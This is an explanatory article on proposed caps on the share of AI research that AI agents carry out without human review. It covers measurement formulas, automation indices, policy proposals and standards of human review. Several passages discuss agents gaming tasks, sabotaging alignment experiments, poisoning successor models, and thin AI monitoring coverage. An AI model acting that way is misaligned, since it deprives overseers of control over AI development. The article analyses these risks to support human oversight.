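# Caps on the share of AI research that AI agents carry out autonomously

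## What a cap on autonomous AI research would limit

A cap on autonomous AI research would limit the fraction of AI research and development that AI systems may carry out without human review. It would apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. It covers ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent's work is autonomous when its result is used without human review. A share cap limits autonomous work to a set percentage of all AI R&D, by some stated measure.

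### One research cycle

In 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation. Agents have since taken over much of the implementation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public account of how people and agents now divide the work, but its figures need some caution because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is reporting on its own staff and product.

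In 2026 a person still usually chooses the research question, such as whether a stricter filter on training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. But agents can suggest a next step. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the human's. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

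The agent then writes most of the code for the filter. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The engineer states the goal and reviews the code, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it merges. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and such a bottleneck gives a company a continuing reason to review less.

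The agent can also run the experiment by starting the jobs, watching for crashes, fixing what breaks and trying again. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Since Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, the task measures how well a model carries out experiments, but provides little evidence of how well it chooses what to try.

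When results arrive, agents draw the charts and look for patterns across runs, while people mostly decide which results to trust. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents also proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another as they studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents carried out almost the whole middle of the research cycle without them. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

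Someone must then decide whether to use the new filter in the next large model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, puts setting direction and priorities at the top of a ladder of research tasks, above engineering, experiments and ideas. Agents have not reached the top of this ladder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

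The last step is the training run. Large runs require rules of thumb and quick interventions, and in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found only limited data on how well AI systems help with such runs. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days.

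The company then uses the finished model internally, often before the public can use it, as the agent in the next cycle. Recursive self-improvement is this loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Anthropic reserves the term for the end point of the process, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point.

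### Three worries

The first worry is that AI could progress faster than the safeguards. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI R&D today, but automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Years of progress might then fit into months. Safety research may not speed up equally because, as Chan and colleagues point out, safety is harder to measure than capability. Legislatures and labour markets also adapt at their own pace. Experts disagree about how likely this scenario is. In a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, some participants expected compounding acceleration, while others expected the steps that AI cannot do to hold back the rest. METR (2026) faulted Anthropic's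 February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. If METR is right, a rule that forbids only full automation would take effect too late, which is an argument for a cap somewhere below 100%.

A second concern is faults that nobody notices. Agents make mistakes because they lack some skill, because someone has tampered with their training data, or because they have learned to score well on a task without doing what it was for. They also produce more than people can check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026, and that of the roughly 100,000 transcripts a week that a monitoring system flagged for further automated review, about 50 reached a human. An agent with goals of its own might also deliberately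 spoil experiments on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or poison the training of later models, according to a blog post also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Toner and colleagues treat goals of this kind as the more speculative part of the case. An outsider could cause similar harm by the more familiar route of compromising a research agent, which has insider-level access to a lab's code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that whoever does so could subtly influence future systems. In either case, the fault may pass to the next model, which then does research itself.

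The third worry is that people will become less able to oversee the research. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A person who approves work they can't follow doesn't understand it and has little, if any, informed control. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors, and a company that needs fewer researchers keeps fewer people with that knowledge. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The counterargument is that agents leave logs and intermediate reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and that people freed from routine coding could spend the time on oversight. Chan and colleagues concede that these people could equally spend it on making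 models more capable.

### The formula and its five open choices

The definition of a share cap translates into one line:

A / T ≤ c

Here the numerator, A, is the amount of autonomous work in some period; the denominator, T, is the total amount of AI R&D in the same period; and the cap, c, is a number between 0 and 1. The formula leaves five things undecided, and each can change a company's legal position.

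What a cap would limit depends partly on which level of automation it counts as autonomous. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic applied this scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint reports that in August 2026, 26% of the company's AI R&D was at level 4 and no measured area was at level 5. A 10% cap that counted only level 5 would therefore not restrict Anthropic, while one that also counted level 4 would put the company at more than twice the limit.

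The share depends as much on which activities count in the denominator, T, as on which count in the numerator. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including chip design when it serves that purpose. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks includes maintaining the stability of the servers that answer customers' requests. Adding an activity that people still do themselves to T lowers the share, even if agents do exactly what they did before.

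Whether a lab complies with a cap can also depend on the unit used to measure the autonomous share. Suppose a lab completes 500 tasks in a week, worth 1,000 human-equivalent hours (the time a skilled person would have needed, whoever did the work). Agents finish 200 of the tasks unreviewed, worth half an hour each, and people do or review the other 300, worth three hours each. The autonomous share is 10% in hours (100 of 1,000) but 40% in tasks (200 of 500), so the lab would meet a 20% cap only if the share were measured in hours.

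Nothing in the formula fixes the value of c, and its effect is less even than it looks. Call R the work that people did or reviewed, so that T = A + R. The cap then becomes

A ≤ R × c / (1 − c)

Under a 20% cap, each hour of human or reviewed work permits 15 minutes of autonomous work. A 50% cap permits one hour, a 90% cap nine hours, and a 95% cap nineteen. Raising the cap from 90% to 95% therefore more than doubles the autonomous work permitted per hour of human or reviewed work, while raising it from 10% to 15% adds only about four minutes.

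Finally, a cap may exempt some work, such as safety research. The rule then has to state whether to subtract exempt work from the numerator only or from the denominator as well. If 30 out of 100 units of work are autonomous and half of those 30 are exempt, subtracting from the numerator only gives a share of 15%, while subtracting from both gives 15 out of 85, or nearly 18%.

Outsiders cannot currently determine either A or T for the industry. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier labs of how much of their research is automated, and Anthropic's voluntary, self-reported figures cover only one company.

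### A share, an absolute limit and a ban

A ban on autonomous research is a cap of zero (c = 0). Under the definition of autonomous work given above, agents could still write every line of code and run every experiment, as long as a person reviewed each result before anyone used it. The pace of research would then depend on the supply of human attention, which Anthropic already describes as scarce. This ban would be far looser than a ban on using agents at all and far stricter than a ban on full automation, which would permit any autonomous share below 100%.

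An absolute limit caps the amount of autonomous work regardless of the total: A ≤ L, where L might be 10,000 human-equivalent hours a month. It differs from a share cap when a lab grows. Suppose a lab has 40,000 hours of human or reviewed work a month and 10,000 hours of autonomous work, a share of 20%. If it expands both fivefold, it still meets a 20% share cap, but 50,000 hours of work now go unreviewed each month. If one unreviewed hour in a thousand contains a serious fault, such faults rise from 10 to 50 a month. An absolute limit of 10,000 hours would have prevented any increase in autonomous work.

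The two rules also give different results when a lab shrinks. If the same lab dismisses half its researchers and its human or reviewed work falls to 20,000 hours, the autonomous share rises to 33% and breaches a 20% cap, although agents do no more unreviewed work than before. The lab's position under an absolute limit would not change. A share cap therefore suits someone who fears that people are losing their place in the process, while an absolute limit suits someone who fears the amount of unchecked work. However, an absolute limit low enough to restrain the largest company may leave a small one free to automate everything.

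A share cap can also be written as a minimum level of human involvement. If all work that people do or review counts as human involvement, a cap of 20% is the same rule as a minimum of 80%. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require minimum levels of human involvement in AI R&D, but they do not propose such a requirement. A speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which GovAI lists among the options for governments, would instead restrict the results of the research, regardless of how much of it agents did.

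## Proposals to limit how much AI research is automated

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and drew up a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One red line concerned AI research. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system must not be able to replicate itself, improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities "without explicit human approval and assistance".

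The red line limits what AI systems can do but sets no numerical cap. How much research it would stop depends on what counts as approval and assistance. If a manager's signature on the finished model is enough, agents could do nearly all the research that led up to it. If a person must approve and help with every step that improves a model, the red line is close to a cap of zero, and it would also restrict routine work that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter training data.

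*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, and it recommends four safeguards for companies whose agents automate much of their AI development. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how agents train and test new systems, and a comprehension audit could test whether staff do. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from automated research, and guard against theft of the software that automates the research.

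These safeguards are meant to reduce risk, and they let the company decide how much research to automate. A company could have agents do all its research and still comply, as long as its staff understood the results and the other safeguards worked. The paper suggests two thresholds for when automation has become significant, but they are meant to aid communication, not to trigger action.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

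In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, that society may need to gain time for security and oversight, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

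The letter proposes no limits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace now. Fortune (2026) calls the text careful and slightly vague, which may be because the signatories disagree with one another, as The Decoder reports. A government could "pace" automated development by capping the share of research that AI agents do autonomously, but it could also ration computing power, delay new models or use another method.

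### Four options for the US government

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes four ways for the US government to influence when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence, known in the paper as pacing. The group spent most of a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training. AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Companies might stockpile data for later training runs, and their human researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

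A less drastic option is to set compute floors, which might reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. These floors limit the resources available for capabilities research, but not how much of it agents do. A company could meet both floors while agents carried out all the research that the remaining 5% supports.

Instead of setting compute floors, the government could restrict which models companies use for research. The group's best guess is a rule that only models trained at least nine months ago may conduct or assist AI R&D. The age requirement is meant to limit capability. If the rule had applied in April 2026, Anthropic would have had to do its research with models that finished training by about July 2025, such as Claude Opus 4. Opus 4's speedup on the company's training-code task was a small fraction of Claude Mythos Preview's.

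The nine-month rule restrains research only slightly when progress is slow, because a model from nine months ago is then nearly as good as the newest one, but much more when progress is fast. AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid could accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The rule should also delay the point at which a model inside a lab is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The public would probably get to use each model before the company uses it for AI R&D, which would give outsiders time to respond.

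The proposal does not restrict the autonomous share, so a lab could let nine-month-old agents do everything without review. Enforcing it would still require some of the same judgement as a share cap, because auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI R&D. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice, and would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. The group also mentions a more complicated version that would permit only models below a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

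The remaining option is a ceiling on risk, which AI Futures Project considers the best of the four if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over some future period lead to an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1% a month. The 1% figure comes from an illustrative scenario in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that scenario at 75%, and guesses that regulation could lower it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three frontier companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

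A short calculation shows what this ceiling does and doesn't control. If each company runs a risk r every month, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe among n companies over m months is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

With r = 1%, three companies and 18 months, P is about 42%, close to the group's target. But such regulation is meant to slow development, and if the same transition took 36 months and every company used its full allowance, P would rise to about 66%. A monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the transition gets longer, or the total risk will grow even if every company complies. The group calls 1% enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

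The group still prefers a risk ceiling because a constant compute floor provides most of its extra time while models are fairly weak. Extra time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more to help with safety research. The group makes the same criticism of the nine-month rule, although its modelling suggests that the rule would slow progress less than compute floors at low capability levels and more at high ones. The same objection would apply to a fixed share cap if it also slowed progress mostly in the early stages.

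The argument against a risk ceiling is that the people who estimate the risk can be pressured. Companies would press them for low numbers, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors apply to every company equally and leave less room for such pressure, since anyone with the right access can check how much computing power went to each purpose. A share cap falls somewhere in between, because it produces a definite number but people must first decide what counts as research and what counts as review.

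AI Futures Project also lists what proposals could act on, including the use of AI to automate AI R&D, and how they could create an incentive, including percentage maximums. Combining those two entries would produce a share cap, or something very close to one, but the group does not combine them. For the use of AI in research, it suggests requiring weaker models or banning models altogether, and its example of a percentage is the compute floors.

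### Thresholds first, then a change of resources

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would wait for evidence of danger before restricting anything. In its version of pacing, experts would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that activity. These could instead go towards deploying existing AI more widely, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

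IFP's limit is on risk, but most of its example thresholds are signs of a dangerous capability. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, and another is a system designing a biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercially available equipment. Others concern how quickly models improve from one version to the next, or how much harm misaligned models cause over a period. A lab could cross any of these thresholds with 5% of its research autonomous, or stay below all of them with 95%. A cap on the share would therefore add something to such thresholds only if a high share is dangerous in itself, for instance because people lose the ability to notice that a threshold is near.

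IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines in advance, including on how much human oversight automated research requires. CAISI could in principle set this as a minimum percentage of human involvement, but IFP does not specify a level. IFP does not think that research automation currently justifies carrying out the plan. It notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup in capability growth as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend.

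The measurements that IFP wants companies to publish include how often people review agents' work on each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed compared with those that people designed. Both would be useful for a share cap, but IFP opposes a legal duty to disclose this information. A legally binding share cap would need such a duty, or inspectors who could collect the numbers themselves.

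### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more convinced than IFP that the pace of progress had already changed. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access to a company), common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He also raised a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). He gave no number at this stage.

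On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Häggström (2026) quotes part of the passage on the speed limit in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In that passage, Amodei describes AI's part in AI research as a spectrum, from mundane jobs that models have done for years to future models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two, a problem that a share cap also has to solve.

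Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend this substantially. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, adds that the law could make narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. Unlike a cap on the share of research done by AI, this provision would not limit how much research the new model could do after the wait, whether or not the research was reviewed.

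Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, he argued that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the delay over time.

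### The dispute over 14 days

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build ever more powerful AI, considers the offer nearly worthless. He assumes that Anthropic will go through six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its own AI, and that progress stops completely during each wait. The six 14-day waits would then delay progress by a total of 84 days. Häggström calls both assumptions optimistic. The second certainly is, because Anthropic can continue its research during the wait with people and the previous model. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days, so much of the disagreement about the length of the delay depends on whether Anthropic or the law imposes it.

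The effect of a wait also depends on the time between models. If a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model available for research on 106 of those days, a 60-day wait on 60, and a 90-day wait on 30. If the wait is longer than the gap between models, a model cannot help with capabilities research until its successor exists. With a nine-month wait, two newer models would exist by then. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be long enough to run some tests on a new model before using it for research, but it changes nothing for most of the cycle. If automation shortened the gap between models to a month, however, the same wait would take up nearly half of it.

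Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He reports that Amodei would like the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do, and he wants the leading companies to stop unilaterally.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He also thinks that Anthropic can move other companies toward safer practices, and that it does so most effectively when it leads the field. If so, a long delay by Anthropic alone could reduce its influence, although Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. The disagreement therefore depends partly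 on what competitors would do. A unilateral delay would add little safety if they simply took the lead with weaker safeguards, but it could add a good deal if they also delayed, or if Anthropic's own models are a large part of the danger.

Anthropic's other recent delay shows that it will accept some disadvantage by acting alone. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, three times as long as the wait. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. However, the decision applied only to that model.

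Mowshowitz criticizes the plan's premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. In his newsletter, thezvi, he writes that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He adds that a company that races to the front to set a good example also encourages others to race, and he considers even Anthropic's example badly inadequate. He asks Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

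Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI rather than set gradual limits. Like the IDAIS red line, the bill targets a capability, but it applies to the system the research produces, not to how a company does the research.

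### How close anyone has come to a percentage

No published proposal appears to set a maximum percentage of AI R&D that agents may carry out autonomously. The compute floors are closest in form because they are percentages of a resource that a company uses for research, but they apply to both human and automated research. The nine-month rule and Amodei's waiting period are closest in subject because both directly restrict the use of AI in AI research. However, they limit which models a company may use and when, not the share of research those models may do. IFP's required level of human oversight could become a cap on that share if CAISI defined it as a percentage.

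| Proposal | Target | Number | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line, 2024 | Capability: self-improvement without human approval and assistance | None | International coordination |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, 2025 | Risk: four safeguards for automated research | No limit on automation | AI developers |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Pace of automated AI development, undefined | None | International effort with US support |
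| AI Futures Project: pause | Capability: no improvement of frontier models for a time | For example, 100% of compute for customers | US government |
| AI Futures Project: compute floors | Share of compute | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety | US government |
| AI Futures Project: older models only | Capability, through the age of the model | At least 9 months | US government |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Risk of existential catastrophe | For example, 1% per company per month | US government, using independent assessors |
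| IFP | Risk: thresholds, then reallocation of resources | None yet | CAISI would write the guidelines |
| Amodei: legal waiting period, November 2026 | Time before a new model may improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency under US law |
| Anthropic's own waiting period, November 2026 | Time before a new model may improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Casar and Sanders bill | Capability: superintelligent AI | None (a complete ban) | US Congress |

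## When research work counts as autonomous

Before CAISI or any other agency could express human oversight as a percentage, it would have to decide which work counts as autonomous. That depends on how much of the work an AI did and how closely a person checked it before anyone used it. These factors can vary independently. A researcher may hand a whole experiment to an agent and then read every line of its code, or she may write half a program herself and never look at the agent's half.

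### Epoch AI's automation scale

Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale is the best-developed way to describe how much of the work an AI did. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote the scale, modeled their work on O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. They found its entries for computer researchers too vague, so they made their own list of AI research tasks and rated each one.

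For the researcher who wants to test a stricter filter on training data, AI adds nothing at level 0. At level 1 it is an occasional convenience for looking up a command or polishing her write-up. At level 2 it assists by noticeably speeding up parts of the job, while she mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it collaborates by writing large pieces of the filter under her close direction, while she makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4 it leads, and after asking for a stricter filter she only supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 she has little or no involvement.

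These definitions describe who does the work more precisely than how it is checked. Only level 2 has the person review everything. Level 3 does not mention review, so a researcher could direct an agent closely and still use long stretches of code that she hasn't read. Level 4 requires approval, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can approve an output without understanding it. Level 5 still allows "little" involvement, which might mean looking briefly at the final chart.

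The Epoch AI researchers call their ratings quite subjective and invite others to find better methods, such as tests inside the labs. They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. An agent that shares its findings directly with other agents doesn't need to write the summary memo a human researcher would. A numerator that includes only tasks people do today could therefore miss some of the work agents do without people.

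### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic used the scale to build the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype first published in September 2026. Mint reports that the company examined its internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. AI models appear to have done at least some of the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for such measurements across labs. A figure of 26% from another company might therefore measure something different.

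In August 2026, the index put 26% of the work at level 4, none at level 5, and more than 90% at level 3 or above. For each level, the table shows how much work a cap would count if it covered that level and above. The last column shows, by subtraction, how much work Anthropic would have to move to a lower level to meet a 20% cap if its total amount of research stayed the same.

| Work counts from | Counted share, August 2026 | Work to move to a lower level under a 20% cap |
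|---|---|---|
| Level 5, autonomous | 0% | None |
| Level 4, leads | 26% | 6% of all AI R&D |
| Level 3, collaborates | More than 90% | More than 70% of all AI R&D |

A cap that counted work from level 3 up would in effect require Anthropic to return to the way it worked before agents. Of the three versions, only the level 4 one changed in effect during 2026. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so a 20% cap would not have restricted the company in winter, but it would have by late summer.

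The 0% at level 5 does not mean that people reviewed everything. As Mint describes Anthropic's use of the scale, an AI at level 5 would identify a problem, decide what work it needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. If an engineer asked for a fix and an agent wrote, tested and deployed it without anyone reading it, the engineer's request would keep that work out of level 5 by this description. A cap on unreviewed work would still have to count it.

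Some evidence suggests that such cases are common. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was on step 3 of his "Steps of AI Adoption" and pushing towards step 4. As Bodkin and colleagues describe his scheme, companies on step 3 rely on automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs, and people intervene only for exceptions. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents. The description of step 3 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of engineers reviewing the code before it merges, though the two may apply to different parts of the company.

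Anthropic's monitoring would not fill the gap, because AI systems do almost all of it. An AI monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second AI system examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today. About 50 of roughly 100,000 transcripts a week reach a person. If those 100,000 are the ones the second system flags, people see only about one transcript in every one to two million this way. People also see agents' work in other ways, but if a rule treated this monitoring as human review, almost no work would count as autonomous.

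People write Slack messages mostly about work they are involved in, so an index that draws heavily on these messages may also tend to miss any work that agents complete and nobody discusses. This is the most important work to count under a cap.

### Five standards of human review

A rule that counts unreviewed work as autonomous has to state what a person must do to review it. The possible standards range in strictness from receiving a notice to being able to explain the work without help. Each can be applied to the training-data filter. An agent has built the filter, tested it on a small model, and reported that the model's mathematics scores went up.

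The shares in the table are for a hypothetical lab that does 1,000 human-equivalent hours of research in a month. People do 200 of those hours, and agents do 800.

| What the person did before use | What the person could notice | Agent hours that meet the standard | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a notice | That the new filter exists | 800 | 0% |
| Clicked "approve" | Anything odd in the notice itself | 720 | 8% |
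| Read the result | That scores on other subjects fell | 480 | 32% |
| Read the code | That test questions slipped into the training data | 160 | 64% |
| Could explain the work unaided | That nobody had a good reason for the filter's cut-off | 40 | 76% |

With no change in what its agents do, this lab complies with a 50% cap if a person only has to read the result for the work not to count as autonomous, but exceeds the cap if someone must read the code.

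A notice is the weakest standard because the person need not do anything. If it arrives after the filter is in use, it isn't review. Requiring a click to approve lets the person refuse, but gives them no information for deciding whether to. Reading the result gives them some information, although the agent usually chose which charts to show. A higher mathematics score looks the same whether the filter worked or the test questions leaked into the training data, and a person can tell which happened only by looking at the code or the data. For work that isn't code, such as choosing which experiment to run next, the reviewer would examine the evidence behind the choice instead.

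Someone can follow each line of the code and still not know why the agent chose that cut-off, what happens to documents in unusual formats, or which other systems depend on the filter. The last standard tests whether the person can answer such questions without the AI's help.

The standards that reveal most about a person's understanding are also the hardest to verify. Software records notices and clicks automatically. Reading leaves weaker evidence, such as comments or time spent on a page, and understanding leaves no record until somebody asks a question. An agency would be tempted to require clicks because they are easy to count, but a company could then supply as many as the rule required. Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar worry from a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to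 do with the risk behind it.

Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity for oversight, meaning its experts, staff time and monitoring tools, from the oversight it achieves. A rule would need this distinction at every step of the ladder, because a lab may employ enough people to read all the code and still skip the reading to save time or money. The numerator should therefore depend on the review that took place rather than on the number of qualified reviewers.

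People disagree about whether review by another AI should count. Some researchers want to automate AI research fully, without human inspection, and the startup Recursive describes automated review that looks for agents gaming their goals. Both acknowledge that safety remains an open research problem. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone makes a strong case that it is safe. In line with this conclusion, a cap by definition counts AI-reviewed work as autonomous unless a person has also reviewed it. If AI reviewers turned out to catch more faults than people do, the cap would push labs towards human review even though it was less effective.

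### Evidence that review thins as output grows

Bodkin and colleagues studied how human review of code has changed as AI writes more of it. They looked at 224 organisations that develop AI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Their sample covered 2,135 public repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026.

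The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By then, at least 17% of proposed changes carried a detectable trace of AI, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

The share of changes that got a formal review barely moved. Among accepted changes without detected AI use, someone other than the author reviewed 77% to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The June 2026 rate for changes with detected AI use was 71%. But this gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of contributors, so it may have more to do with which projects use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

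Reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 on changes without detected AI use (46% of the earlier rate) and 1.4 on changes with it (36%). The amount of review over these two years would therefore have fallen by more than half under a rule that measured comments per line, but stayed almost the same if the rule defined review as formal approval.

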